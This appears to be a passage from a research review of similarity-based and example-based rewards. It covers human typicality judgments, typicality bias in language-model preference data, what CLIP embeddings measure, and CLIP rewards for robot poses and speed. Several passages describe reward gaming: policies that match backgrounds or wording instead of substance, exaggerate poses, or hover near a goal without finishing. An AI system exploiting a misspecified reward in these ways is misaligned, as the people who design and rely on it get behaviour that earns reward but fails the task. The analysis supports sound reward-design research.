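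The students then judged 128 pairs of figures. For each pair, one group said which figure was a better example of a given category, and the other said which was more typical. Some figures had sizes or shades from the familiar range, and others had more extreme ones. In many pairs, only one figure belonged to the category. Both groups strongly preferred that figure, even if it was extreme and the non-member looked familiar. Resemblance to the figures they had studied didn't noticeably affect either group's choices in these pairs.

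The crucial pairs contained two members of the same category. Suppose category A requires the octagon to be larger than the square. In one figure the octagon was somewhat larger, as in training, and in the other the size difference was much greater than any the students had seen. The first figure is closer to the central tendency, but the second is a stronger instance of the relation that defines the category.

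Students asked to choose the better example strongly preferred the extreme figure. Those asked to choose the more typical figure split about evenly between the ordinary and extreme figures overall, but most of them consistently chose one or the other. Both sets of students had the same training and learned equally fast, so the wording of the question probably caused the difference.

The figures had no use, so none was better than another in the way that one explanation of an exam question is better than another. The extreme figure counts as ideal only because it has more of what defines the category. The experiment therefore can't show that asking for better examples produces higher-quality ones. Kittur and colleagues call for tests with real-world categories.

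Rein and colleagues ran such a test. Earlier participants had listed the properties of an ideal member or an average member of a category. The ideal predator, for example, was smart, strong, agile, cunning and camouflaged. Another 46 students then rated how good an example each of these descriptions was on an 11-point scale. Half of the 24 categories depended on a role that something plays, as with predators, gifts and jobs. The other half were artifacts that people recognize mainly by their features, such as chairs and trucks.

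| Category | Average member | Ideal member |
|---|---|---|
| All role categories | 6.6 | 6.9 |
| Customer | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| Job | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| Gift | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| All artifact categories | 7.6 | 6.3 |
| Beer | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| Television | 7.6 | 6.2 |

People rated the average member a better example than the ideal member in all twelve artifact categories. Even in the twelve role categories, they rated the ideal member only slightly higher overall, and they rated the average member higher in four. An ideal beer is presumably a better beer than an average one, but people consider it a much worse example of beer. When people rate how good an example something is, they are at least partly judging how well it represents the category, regardless of its quality.

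### How to ask for examples

The wording of a request can therefore change which examples people choose. If a designer asks for typical cases of a robot tidying a table, some people may choose ordinary attempts while others choose unusually thorough ones. The average of their choices would be a level of tidiness between the two, which perhaps neither group had in mind. Using a separate prototype for each group would avoid this, as would a reward that compares behavior with its nearest example.

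Asking for good examples would probably shift people's choices toward the ideal if they think of tidying as serving a purpose. If they think of it as a familiar kind of activity with characteristic features, they might choose the average again, as they did with beer. The safest approach is to state the purpose and ask about it directly, for instance with "Which table would you prefer to come home to?" This is an extrapolation, because none of these studies tested how people choose examples for training an AI system.

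People may also have a sensible reason to choose average examples. In the experiment with ideal and average members, Rein and colleagues also told participants that a member had some unnamed property and asked what percentage of the category shared it. Participants generalized more from average members than from ideal ones, even in the role categories, where the mean ratings were 6.1 for average members and 5.2 for ideal ones. An average example is a better guide to the rest of the category. Someone who thinks the task is to teach a system what tidying is, rather than what excellent tidying is, could reasonably prefer an average example.

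Better examples raise the ceiling but don't remove it. To favor behavior beyond them, the designer would have to change the formula as well.

### When people like typical things more

Many designers ask people which of two outputs they prefer, rather than asking about categories, and typicality can affect that answer too. Galton found in 1879 that a portrait made by combining photographs of several faces looked more attractive than the individual faces. Later researchers found that people also prefer typical birds, fish, cars and abstract patterns. One explanation is that typical things are easier for the mind to process, and that this ease feels pleasant.

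Vogel and colleagues doubted that people always like typical things more. They argued that a typical member reminds people more strongly of its category, so people should like it more than other members if they like the category, and less if they dislike it. They showed 97 students two categories of dot patterns, called Acks and Blubs. Every pattern from one category appeared with a pleasant picture, such as a puppy, and every pattern from the other with an unpleasant one, such as dental treatment. The students then rated from 1 to 9 how much they liked the two prototypes and some other patterns.

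In the category with pleasant pictures, the prototype averaged 6.30, compared with 6.00 for less typical patterns that were also new to the students. In the category with unpleasant pictures, the prototype averaged lower than the others, at 4.01 against 4.20. A second experiment with 80 students dropped the names and didn't mention categories. The differences were slightly larger, at 6.22 against 5.81 in the pleasant category and 3.35 against 3.68 in the unpleasant one. In a third experiment, the preference for typical patterns in the pleasant category appeared again, but the dislike of typical patterns in the unpleasant category was not statistically significant.

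A collection of preferred examples is almost by definition a category with a good reputation. People may therefore like its central members slightly more than they otherwise would, and favor such members when choosing further examples. The effect in these experiments was small, at most about 0.4 points on a nine-point scale. The dot patterns also had no purpose, and so no ideal. The experiments therefore can't show whether people would still prefer the average if a clearly better member were available.

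### Familiar wording in preference data

In text, the closest equivalent of the typical member is the predictable phrase. Language model developers commonly collect human ratings of answers and train the model to produce answers that would be rated highly. If raters favor familiar wording, the model will learn to favor it too. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call the raters' preference typicality bias and, citing the same research, give ease of processing as one of its likely causes.

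They represent the reward as a sum:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π(y | x) + ε(x)

Here x is the user's request, y is the answer, r_true is the answer's true quality, and ε(x) is noise. The probability π(y | x) comes from a base model, a language model trained to predict text but not trained on human ratings. Such a model gives high probability to familiar wording. If α is greater than zero, the more predictable of two equally good answers gets the higher reward.

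To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with the same correctness rating, and found that the more predictable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of about 0.07. When the difference in predictability between two answers went from one standard deviation below its average to one above, the first answer's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points.

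That is a substantial effect, but the word "bias" may overstate it. Equally correct answers can differ in clarity, organization and completeness, all of which affect how helpful an answer is. Clear writing is often predictable, so some of the estimated α may reflect quality that the correctness rating doesn't capture.

The rest of the paper offers some evidence that less typical answers can be nearly as good. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers together with their probabilities, which makes the answers more varied. Averaged across models, a diversity score for stories rose from 22.2 to 34.7, while quality fell slightly from 59.3 to 56.5. For poems, diversity rose from 11.4 to 21.9 and quality hardly changed, from 61.9 to 61.0. But another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assigned the quality scores, so they don't show how human readers would rate the answers.

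Training can amplify even a modest preference for familiar wording. A standard method maximizes the reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for departing from the base model. As *Verbalized Sampling* derives, the best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to

π(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose two jokes are equally good, and the base model tells one of them 75% of the time and the other 25%. Without typicality bias, γ is 1 and these shares stay the same. If α equals β, then γ is 2, the odds rise from 3:1 to 9:1, and the model tells the more typical joke 90% of the time. The estimates of 0.57 and 0.65 can't be used directly in this formula, because they apply to the average log probability per token, while the derivation uses the log probability of the whole answer.

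The formula doesn't imply a ceiling on quality, because a better answer can still win if its advantage in r_true outweighs its unfamiliar wording. Typicality bias matters most between answers of similar quality, and it makes small improvements hard to reinforce when they are worded unusually. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that more ratings wouldn't help, since the raters' preference would be just as strong in a larger dataset. It also finds that models trained to imitate texts can produce more varied output than those texts, so training doesn't always narrow a model's output.

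Language models now do much of the rating that people used to do, and they may have picked up the same preference. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) looked for it in two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Versions from successive stages of training wrote short stories, then chose between stories written by the other family. Training made the writing more predictable. When scored by a model from the other family, stories from the trained OLMo-2 versions were 7 to 9% less surprising per token, and those from the trained Zephyr versions were 24 to 25% less surprising.

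The models changed much less as judges. When asked which story was better, none of the trained versions showed an estimated increase of even one percentage point in their preference for predictable stories, though the data can't rule out an increase of about five points for the pairs that differed most. The evidence comes from two model families with 7 billion parameters each and only ten story prompts, but it is still a reason not to assume that a model that writes predictably must also reward predictable writing.

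The wording of the question mattered here as well. Nik Khah and Bahreini checked whether each judge preferred a story to the same words in random order. All versions passed when asked which text was better. When asked which was more creative, the base models passed but every trained version failed, and one chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. Scrambled text is unpredictable without being a better story, so a reward for being atypical would be no more reliable a measure of quality than a reward for being typical.

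## Whether closeness in a machine embedding measures typicality

Psychologists build similarity spaces from people's judgments, so an item near the center of a category is one that people find similar to the category's other members. A similarity reward uses a space that a neural network has learned, whose center may be different. The criticism that these rewards favor typical behavior assumes that the two kinds of space roughly agree.

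A behavior can score high because it is typical of its category, because it resembles what is common in the network's training data, or because it shares surface features with the examples, such as colors or wording. A behavior can have one of these properties without the others. A penguin is an atypical bird, but the web probably has more pictures of penguins than of dunnocks, which are more typical small brown birds. And a photo of a penguin on a lawn may share more colors and textures with a photo of a football on a lawn than with one of a penguin on ice.

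### Conformity in CLIP

Much of the evidence about commonness concerns CLIP, a model with one network for images and another for text, which share an embedding space. OpenAI trained CLIP on batches of images paired with their captions. Each training step increases the cosine similarity between each image and its own caption and reduces the image's similarity to the other captions in the batch.

Levi and Gilboa (2025), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, define the conformity of an item as its average cosine similarity to all the other items in a dataset:

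C(x) = average of cos(x, y) over every other item y

Conformity was calculated separately for the images and captions in MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photos. Images with high conformity showed scenes that could be almost anywhere, while those with low conformity often showed distinctive people or objects. Among captions of equal length, the more exotic ones had lower conformity.

Levi and Gilboa attribute this to how CLIP's training handles similar pairs in the same batch. If two photos both show people surfing, training pushes each photo away from the other's caption, even though either caption would fit. This happens more often with common scenes. The resulting penalty is smaller if a common scene lies near the average embedding, where it is moderately similar to everything. They therefore predict that frequent themes in the training data end up near the average.

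The test of this prediction is partly circular, because it uses conformity to decide which themes are common. The reported correlation of 0.9998 between conformity and cosine similarity to the average embedding is mostly arithmetic, because for embeddings of length one, the average of x · y over all items y is x · m, where m is the average embedding. The real support for the prediction is that the pictures and captions with the highest conformity look common to a human reader, while those with the lowest look unusual. A count of how often each theme occurs in the training data would be stronger evidence.

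Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*, relate conformity to two other measures of how common an image is. One estimates the image's probability from how its embedding compares with the overall distribution of embeddings. The other is the embedding's length before rescaling, which they describe as greater for frequent images. Their results imply that conformity correlates at about 0.63 with the probability estimate and 0.73 with length. But all three measures come from embeddings, so their agreement can't establish that they track frequency in the training data. Length may also work differently for text, since Levi and Gilboa found that the longest caption embeddings in MS-COCO belonged to unusual captions, such as "I am not sure what this image is."

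### How commonness enters a reward

Conformity measures closeness to the average of everything, whereas a similarity reward measures closeness to preferred examples. The two are related, though. If all embeddings have length one, the cosine similarity between a new behavior x and an example e is

x · e = x · m + x · (e − m)

The term x · m is the conformity of the new behavior, which doesn't depend on the example. The rest measures how well the behavior matches what sets the example apart from the average.

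Suppose a designer rewards similarity to a picture of someone kneeling. The reward is the sum of a picture's conformity and its match to what is distinctive about the example. An ordinary-looking picture with a conformity of 0.60 and a match of 0.20 scores 0.80. Another picture with a conformity of 0.50 and a match of 0.28 scores 0.78. The ordinary-looking picture scores higher even though it matches the distinctive part less well. Subtracting similarity to an average embedding, as Pappone and colleagues did with explanations, removes this advantage.

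The situation is different when the reward compares a picture with a sentence. Uchiyama and colleagues show that if CLIP has learned its task perfectly, the similarity between image i and text t is

sim(i, t) = (1/a) · log[p(t | i) / p(t)] + a constant for that image

Here p(t) is how often the text occurs overall, p(t | i) is how often it occurs with that image, and a is a scaling factor. Suppose "a dog" is 1 in 100 captions overall and 1 in 4 captions for a certain photo, a ratio of 25. "A Dalmatian catching a red frisbee" might be 1 in 10 million captions overall and 1 in 1,000 for the photo, a ratio of 10,000. The Dalmatian caption gets the higher similarity, even though "a dog" is the more common caption for that photo. The same formula holds with image and text exchanged, so for a fixed sentence, a picture doesn't get a higher similarity just because it is common.

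Real models only approximate this, but some evidence is consistent with it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) counted how many training captions matched various descriptions of objects, and found that rarer descriptions tended to have higher CLIP similarity to the images, possibly because they are more specific. Levi and Gilboa also measured the conformity of captions from a system trained with rewards for CLIP similarity to the image, and found them even less common than captions written by people.

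However, the picture with the highest ratio for a sentence is the one that most strongly indicates that sentence, and it could be an exaggerated version of the goal rather than a good one.

### Typicality in language embeddings

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared more than 40 language models with human ratings from three classic 1970s studies covering 1,049 items in 34 categories. People in those studies judged, for example, how good an example of furniture a chair is. The researchers calculated the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each item's name and its category's name. They then measured how closely the items' order by similarity matched their order by human rating, using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

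BERT, an older model designed to represent text rather than generate it, reached 0.38. Most text-generating models, such as the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, stayed below 0.15. These figures come from the models' input layers, which represent each word without context. The deeper layers that were best at separating categories did even worse on typicality.

The embeddings were much better at separating categories. When an algorithm grouped the items by their embeddings, the groups matched the human categories with a score of about 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. So the embeddings tend to put robins and penguins in the same group, but are a poor guide to which one people consider the better example of a bird. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025) reports a similar contrast for pictures of 30 types of rock. The models' similarity scores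 agreed strongly with people's ratings when averaged over whole types, but only modestly for individual pairs of pictures. However, most pairs had only one or two human ratings, which would by itself weaken the agreement for individual pairs.

A prototype reward uses similarity to the average of a category's members, which is different from similarity to the category's name. Vemuri, Shah and Varma (2024), in *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?*, tested both on 27 categories. For the human data, 250 people listed as many members of each category as they could in 30 seconds. The researchers measured an item's typicality by the share of people who named it, so their measure also reflects how familiar the item is.

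| Embedding of each item | Compared with | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Name, in MiniLM (the best language model) | Average of the category's members | 0.43 |
| Name, in CLIP | Category name | 0.41 |
| Pictures, in CLIP | Average of the category's members | 0.27 |
| Pictures, in ViT-Huge (the best vision-only model) | Average of the category's members | 0.15 |
| Pictures, in CLIP | Category name | 0.10 |

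Suppose we pick two members of a category at random and guess that the one closer to the average is more typical. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the guess is right about 65% of the time when the correlation is 0.43 and about 55% of the time when it is 0.15, compared with 50% by chance.

The correlations for pictures may overstate how well similarity rewards track typicality. Vemuri and colleagues averaged the embeddings of about 20 or more pictures of each item. In a pilot test with birds and an older vision network, this method gave a correlation of 0.24. When they instead used one random picture per item, the correlation averaged 0.09 over 100 attempts and ranged from −0.25 to 0.47. A robot's reward often depends on a single image, which is closer to the one-picture version.

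### Typicality judgments of individual pictures

Inbar and Golan (2025), in *From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments*, used people's judgments of the pictures themselves. For each category, 30 to 33 people saw five pictures and chose the most and least typical. Inbar and Golan kept the 785 categories to which all five pictures clearly belonged. They took embeddings from five vision networks and combined each with the prototype model, the exemplar model and a decision-bound model. The decision-bound model draws a boundary between the category and others, and scores a picture by how far it lies on the category's side.

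The decision-bound score keeps rising with distance from the boundary, so, like the ideal-direction model of Voorspoels and colleagues, it favors extreme members over central ones. But its direction is the one that best separates the category from others, and members may not get better in that direction. A reward based on this score might be higher for a kneeling pose that nobody could mistake for standing than for one that is stable or comfortable.

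The most accurate combination was a prototype model with embeddings from a network trained to classify images. It identified both the most and the least typical picture in 15.3% of cases. Guessing would achieve 5%, and predicting one person's choices from everyone else's achieves about 33%, so the model got a little over a third of the way from chance to the practical limit. No combination was significantly better than all the others. The decision-bound models were the best at classifying pictures, but not at predicting typicality.

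This is some evidence that closeness to an average tracks typicality in pictures. The data couldn't settle which model is right, so they don't show that human typicality has a center rather than a direction. Simulations suggest that the models make different predictions, so larger experiments might settle the question.

### Which examples people choose

In *What Makes a Good Example?*, Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026) studied a choice more like the one a designer makes. They showed 24 adults three species of invented creatures. Each species varied gradually between two extreme forms. The participants chose one, two or three creatures to teach someone else about the species.

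In one vision network, cosine similarity to the creature at the midpoint of the range fell smoothly toward both extremes. Closeness in an embedding can thus track centrality well in a simple category, though the researchers had selected the creatures partly to get this pattern. In a second network, the creature closest to the rest was on average 38% of the way along the range, rather than 50%.

When participants could choose only one creature, the midpoint was the most popular choice, at 26.4%, followed by the two extremes at 12.5% each. With two choices, the most popular pair was the two extremes, and with three, the most popular set was the two extremes and the midpoint. A model that picked the individually most typical creatures was the worst at predicting the sets of two and three. Its average error was above 0.4, compared with less than 0.12 for a model that picked creatures so that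 every member of the species resembled at least one of them.

People who can give several examples to teach a category may therefore avoid typical ones. A prototype reward can still favor typical behavior, since the average of the two extremes may lie near the midpoint.

### Surface resemblance

Researchers can test whether an embedding reflects surface resemblance or meaning by using sentences where the two conflict. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) used sets of three sentences in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*: an original, a paraphrase, and a misleading sentence that shares many words with the original but means something different. For "the dog chased the cat," the paraphrase might be "a hound ran after the cat" and the misleading sentence "the cat chased the dog." A model passes if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other in its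 embedding than either is to the misleading sentence.

Embedding models trained specifically to capture meaning passed almost every time when the misleading sentence was about a different person or thing. They struggled when the sentence changed only an attribute, such as color or size, or a relation, such as who did what to whom. Getting one of these details wrong can make an explanation or a set of instructions incorrect.

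Numbers cause similar problems. 900 differs from 100 in one digit and from 899 in all three, though it is much closer in value to 899. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that in 19 of 24 embedding models, similarity between quantities tracked how they were written more than their values. In document search, *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) found that embedding-based systems can rank short passages and literal matches above passages that contain the answer.

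For pictures, the evidence comes from *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024). The study used 4.7 million human choices of which of three objects was least like the other two, and 20 million such choices computed from the similarity of embeddings in a vision network, VGG-16. It then identified the properties that explained each set of choices. Human choices depended mainly on what the objects were, such as whether they were food, while the network's depended more on visual properties such as being round, green or stringy. VGG-16 dates from 2014, but four other networks also relied more on appearance than people did.

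### What a policy would learn

The strongest evidence is that closeness in an embedding reflects surface resemblance, because these tests directly separate resemblance from meaning. There is moderate evidence that closeness reflects commonness when a reward compares pictures with pictures, and much less when it compares pictures with sentences. Closeness tracks human typicality only weakly, at least in general-purpose embeddings. None of these studies tested behavior such as kneeling or sweeping, and an embedding trained on a single task might track typicality better.

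The ceiling holds even if closeness in the embedding only weakly tracks what people find typical, because the argument doesn't depend on people finding the highest-scoring behavior typical. But what the embedding measures affects which behavior the policy learns and how bad that behavior can be.

If a score mainly reflected typicality, a policy trained on it would move toward the ordinary way of doing the task. It would lose both the faults of the worst examples and the strengths of the best, which can be a disadvantage when the goal is to stand out. *Unforgettable Lessons from Forgettable Images* (2024) found that pictures were more memorable the farther they were from their category's average embedding, so a reward for closeness to that average would tend to favor less memorable ones.

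A reward for commonness would pull the policy toward whatever is frequent in the embedding model's training data, even if the examples are different. This could make the policy worse than its examples if they show a skilled but rare technique. Rewarding rarity would not be a reliable fix. Uchiyama and colleagues trained small CLIP models on the quarter of image-caption pairs farthest from the average. Accuracy on a standard image-recognition test was 3.1% when they selected pairs by caption and 1.1% when they selected by image, compared with 2.5% without selection.

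A policy rewarded for surface resemblance could learn to copy the examples' wording, colors or camera angle while getting the substance wrong. It might do worse than every example and still receive close to the maximum reward.

A designer can check for this before training by changing one feature of a preferred example at a time. For a kneeling robot, the designer could score a good pose in front of a new background and a clumsy pose in front of the original one. If the clumsy pose scores higher, the policy may earn more reward from matching the background than from kneeling well.

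## Goals given as a sentence, a picture or an end state

A policy can't be better or worse than a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling," but the formula for a reward based on that sentence may still have a peak beyond which better behavior scores lower. If a reward depends only on where a policy ends up, the policy may be free to get there faster or more smoothly than any demonstrator did.

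### How CLIP turns a sentence into a reward

Most of these rewards use CLIP, the model with a shared embedding space for images and text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, describe how they trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet, in batches of 32,768. For each image, the model has to pick out the right caption from the batch. If simᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between image i and caption j, the loss for image i is

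lossᵢ = −log [ exp(a · simᵢᵢ) / (exp(a · simᵢ₁) + … + exp(a · simᵢₙ)) ]

Training applies the same loss in the other direction, from each caption to the images, and averages the two. The model learns the scaling factor a, which starts at about 14 and can't exceed 100. When a is 100, a caption that is 0.05 more similar to an image than another caption is favored by odds of about 148 to 1. Training therefore creates little pressure to make the differences in similarity large.

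The loss also doesn't train similarity to reflect degree. It trains the model to match a photo of a jogger more closely to its own caption than to the others, but provides no signal about which of two runners is faster, except where captions happen to mention it.

To use CLIP as a reward, a designer writes a sentence l that describes the goal. At each step the simulator renders an image of the state s, and the reward is

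R(s) = cos(text embedding of l, image embedding of s)

### Eight poses for a humanoid

In 2023, Rocamonde and colleagues tried this reward on eight poses for a simulated humanoid, with one sentence for each.

| Pose | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Kneeling, lotus position, standing up, arms raised, splits | 100% each |
| Hands on hips | 64% |
| Standing on one leg | 0% |
| Arms crossed | 0% |

One of the researchers watched 100 attempts at each pose and counted an attempt as successful if the robot held the pose for at least half the time steps. The researchers suspect that the humanoid's round feet make standing on one leg very hard or impossible, and that CLIP can't distinguish crossed arms or hands on hips from ordinary standing.

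Training to kneel succeeded only with the largest of the four CLIP models tested, and the other three had a success rate of 0%. With the simulator's original colors and camera position, the success rate for kneeling was 36%. More realistic textures raised it to 91%, and a better camera angle raised it to 100%.

These results show that a policy with no skill can learn an acceptable pose from a goal given as a sentence. We can't tell from them whether the reward limits how well the policy can perform, because an unsteady kneel counts the same as a perfect one and there is no example performance to compare with the policy's.

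Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, used a pass-or-fail reward. They used CLIP to estimate the probability that an image shows the desired goal rather than one of several other goals. If the probability exceeded a threshold, the agent received a reward of 1 and the episode ended. All results above the threshold earn the same reward, so it neither penalizes a better result nor encourages one. Within their training budget, they never saw the CLIP reward keep rising while true success fell.

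### What later work found

Rocamonde and colleagues expected larger models to overcome most of the limitations they found. Research results from 2025 and 2026 are more mixed, especially for robot arms that handle objects.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MARVL*, plotted the CLIP reward over a successful attempt at pressing a button. The reward fluctuated widely and often dropped as the robot got closer to the goal. They also embedded images from five tasks, each filmed from three viewpoints, and found that the embeddings clustered by viewpoint instead of by task. *Preference VLM* (2025) finds that the reward follows some of an expert's progress but is often too coarse for manipulation. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes a comparison of several ways to get rewards from vision-language models, in which training a reward model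 on an AI system's preferences worked better than measuring similarity between embeddings. However, the trained model also produced noisy rewards and sometimes encouraged unwanted behavior.

Larger models may not solve all of this. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) argues that no embedding space that relies on cosine similarity can have all the properties that common vision-language tasks require. It proposes comparing each word with each patch of the image instead of reducing the text and the image to one embedding each.

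*Reward-Zero* (2026) is more favorable to CLIP. It used 18 steps forward from six episodes to test whether a score rises when a robot makes progress. CLIP similarity did better than first having a model describe each image in words, and took about 5 milliseconds per image instead of 2 seconds. But the signal was noisier in tasks with small or partly hidden objects.

Zhou and colleagues also got good results, after substantial fixes. They retrained the image network on 500 images from several viewpoints, divided each task into stages, and suppressed changes in the embedding that were unrelated to the current stage. Their policies matched those trained on a hand-written reward at pressing a button and closing a window, and did better at pushing an object and opening a door. But they also rewarded the robot for completing the task, so premise 4 of the ceiling argument (that nothing else in training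 rewards quality) was false.

### Measuring progress from a baseline to the goal

One of the methods that inspired these repairs comes from Rocamonde and colleagues, who call it goal-baseline regularization. The designer writes a second sentence that describes the ordinary situation, such as "a humanoid robot." Let g, b and s be the embeddings of the goal sentence, the baseline sentence and the current image, all rescaled to length one. The reward is

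R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖α · proj(s) + (1 − α) · s − g‖²

Here proj(s) is the point closest to s on the straight line through b and g, and α is a number from 0 to 1. If α is 0, the formula reduces to cosine similarity with the goal sentence. If α is 1, only the position along the line matters, and differences such as the color of the background drop out to the extent that they are unrelated to it. Let u be this position, with u = 0 at the baseline and u = 1 at the goal. Then

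R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖g − b‖² (u − 1)²

Even at full projection, the reward measures distance from the goal point. Suppose the goal and baseline sentences have a cosine similarity of 0.8, which makes ‖g − b‖² equal to 0.4. The reward is then 0.8 at the baseline and 1 at the goal, but it falls back to 0.8 at u = 2, which is twice as far from the baseline as the goal is.

A policy may never get far enough for this to matter, though. The definition of u works out to

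u = ½ + (s · g − s · b) / ‖g − b‖²

An image passes the goal in this example only if its similarity to the goal sentence exceeds its similarity to the baseline sentence by more than 0.2. When the scaling factor a is 100, a difference of 0.2 corresponds to odds of about 485 million to 1 in CLIP's training task. Most images probably fall well short of that difference, so the reward still rises with progress. The peak is easier to reach with pictures than with sentences, because an image of the robot can match a goal picture almost exactly.

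Rocamonde and colleagues tested the method on kneeling by comparing the reward with human yes-or-no labels of whether each image showed kneeling. Projection improved the agreement, particularly for the smaller models, and most intermediate values of α did better than 0 or 1. Because the labels didn't record degrees of kneeling, the test couldn't detect a penalty for going beyond the goal.

### Rewarding a change in the right direction

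Another formula has no goal point at all. Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, used it in one of their comparisons:

r(s) = (F(s) − F(s₀)) · (L(x) − L(x₀))

F and L are CLIP's image and text embeddings, and s₀ is the first image of the episode. If the instruction x is "open the microwave," for example, x₀ is its opposite, "close the microwave." The reward is the dot product of the change in the image embedding since s₀ and the difference between the text embeddings of x and x₀. It keeps rising as the image moves further in the chosen direction, as in the ideal-direction model that Voorspoels and colleagues fitted to human judgments.

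Whether normalization brings back a ceiling depends on what the designer normalizes:

- If the embeddings keep their original lengths, the formula has no peak. The only limit is how far CLIP's image embeddings can move.
- If every embedding has length one, the reward is bounded, because a point on a sphere can move only so far in any direction. The maximum lies well past the goal, however. For two sentences with a cosine similarity of 0.8, the angle between them is about 37 degrees, and the reward keeps rising for another 72 degrees beyond the goal sentence.
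- If the designer rescales the two changes themselves, the reward becomes the cosine of the angle between them. Any change in exactly the right direction then scores 1, however small it is.

Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022) had compared changes in this way earlier, in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, using both the cosine and the distance between the two changes. The distance formula again peaks at the goal. The cosine was better at picking out successful states when the goal was a pair of pictures, and the distance was better when the goal was a pair of sentences.

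When embeddings have length one and both methods use the same two sentences, full projection and the dot product rank all images short of the goal identically, because both depend only on how much more similar an image is to one sentence than to the other. Their rankings differ only for images past the goal.

### A goal with degrees

Running fast comes in degrees, unlike kneeling, which is roughly yes-or-no. Suppose the baseline sentence is "a robot standing," the goal is "a robot running fast," and their cosine similarity is again 0.8. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the image embedding moves in a straight line from the baseline through the goal and beyond as the robot speeds up.

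| Behavior | Position u | Full projection | Dot product of changes | Cosine of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | undefined |
| Jogging | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Running fast | 1 | 1.00 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Sprinting | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 1 |

Only the dot product favors sprinting over running fast. Full projection gives a sprint and a jog the same score, and the cosine doesn't reward going faster than a jog.

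This argument depends heavily on the assumption about speed, but a single image shows only a long stride, a forward lean and perhaps a blurred background. A policy rewarded for "a robot running fast" would learn to look like a photo of a sprinter, possibly without covering much ground. With the dot product, it could keep gaining reward by exaggerating the pose. A reward without a peak favors better behavior only if the direction in the embedding corresponds to what makes the behavior better.

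The experiments of Adeniji and colleagues don't settle this question, because they used the rewards only for an early phase of practice and then used a hand-written reward to train the robot to pick up a cup. Practice with the displacement reward worked reasonably well. Their main method used R3M, a model trained on videos of people, to score how well an instruction describes the change since the start of the episode. In one version without a bonus for exploration, they replaced the instructions with snippets of Shakespeare, and the robot later learned to pick up the cup about as well as it did after practice with relevant instructions. Some of the benefit may therefore come from practicing varied behavior rather than from what the rewards mean.

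### Speed when only the end state counts

Premise 2 of the ceiling argument is that the distance measures every way behavior can be better. A reward that compares only the end state doesn't measure how long the policy took or how much effort it used. A policy trained on that reward isn't limited to the human demonstrator's pace, whereas *VOLT* (2026) notes that a policy trained to copy demonstrations directly is.

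Discounting can even turn this freedom into an incentive. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for every step it spends at the goal and nothing before that, and each later step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before. If it arrives at step T and stays, the total is

0.99ᵀ + 0.99ᵀ⁺¹ + … = 0.99ᵀ / (1 − 0.99)

Arriving at step 50 gives a discounted return of about 60.5, and arriving at step 100 gives about 36.6. If the demonstrator took 100 steps, the reward favors a policy that takes 50. The faster policy can also score higher without discounting if episodes have a fixed length. In an episode of 200 steps, the faster robot spends 150 steps at the goal and the slower one 100.

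The reward doesn't penalize a policy for using less energy than the demonstrator, but it encourages this only when saving energy also saves time.

Nam, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *SpeedAug*, tested the incentive for speed on robot arms. They started from policies trained to copy human demonstrations, then continued training with a reward of 1 for success and a discount factor below 1. In simulation, the robots became two to three times faster while succeeding more than 99% of the time. After 16 minutes of practice, a real robot moved 1.8 times as many objects in the same amount of time.

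Their reward was a success check, not a similarity score, but an accurate end-state comparison would create the same incentive. The incentive can take a long time to work, because a policy that has only copied slow movements rarely tries fast ones. Nam and colleagues therefore first trained their policies on demonstrations sped up by random amounts. In a simulated kitchen, a policy trained this way then needed 13 million practice steps to become 1.5 times faster with 99% success, while one trained only on demonstrations at the original speed needed 28 million.

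Partial credit for similarity can weaken the incentive to reach the goal. Suppose a robot gets 0.9 per step for being close to the goal, and the episode ends with a reward of 1 when it arrives. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying close forever is worth 90, so the robot gets more reward by never finishing. *Dejavu* (2025) warns of a similar failure in which a robot finds a pose that looks right and ends up "vibrating in place." The paper's reward distinguishes moving toward the target from staying near it, and includes a term that discourages long attempts.

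### Robots that outperform constrained demonstrators

People who control a robot with a joystick often can't use all of its abilities. In *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) studied demonstrators who reach the right goal, but slowly, because of such constraints. The paper's reward uses the demonstrations only to learn how close each state is to the goal, and doesn't compare the robot's actions with the demonstrator's.

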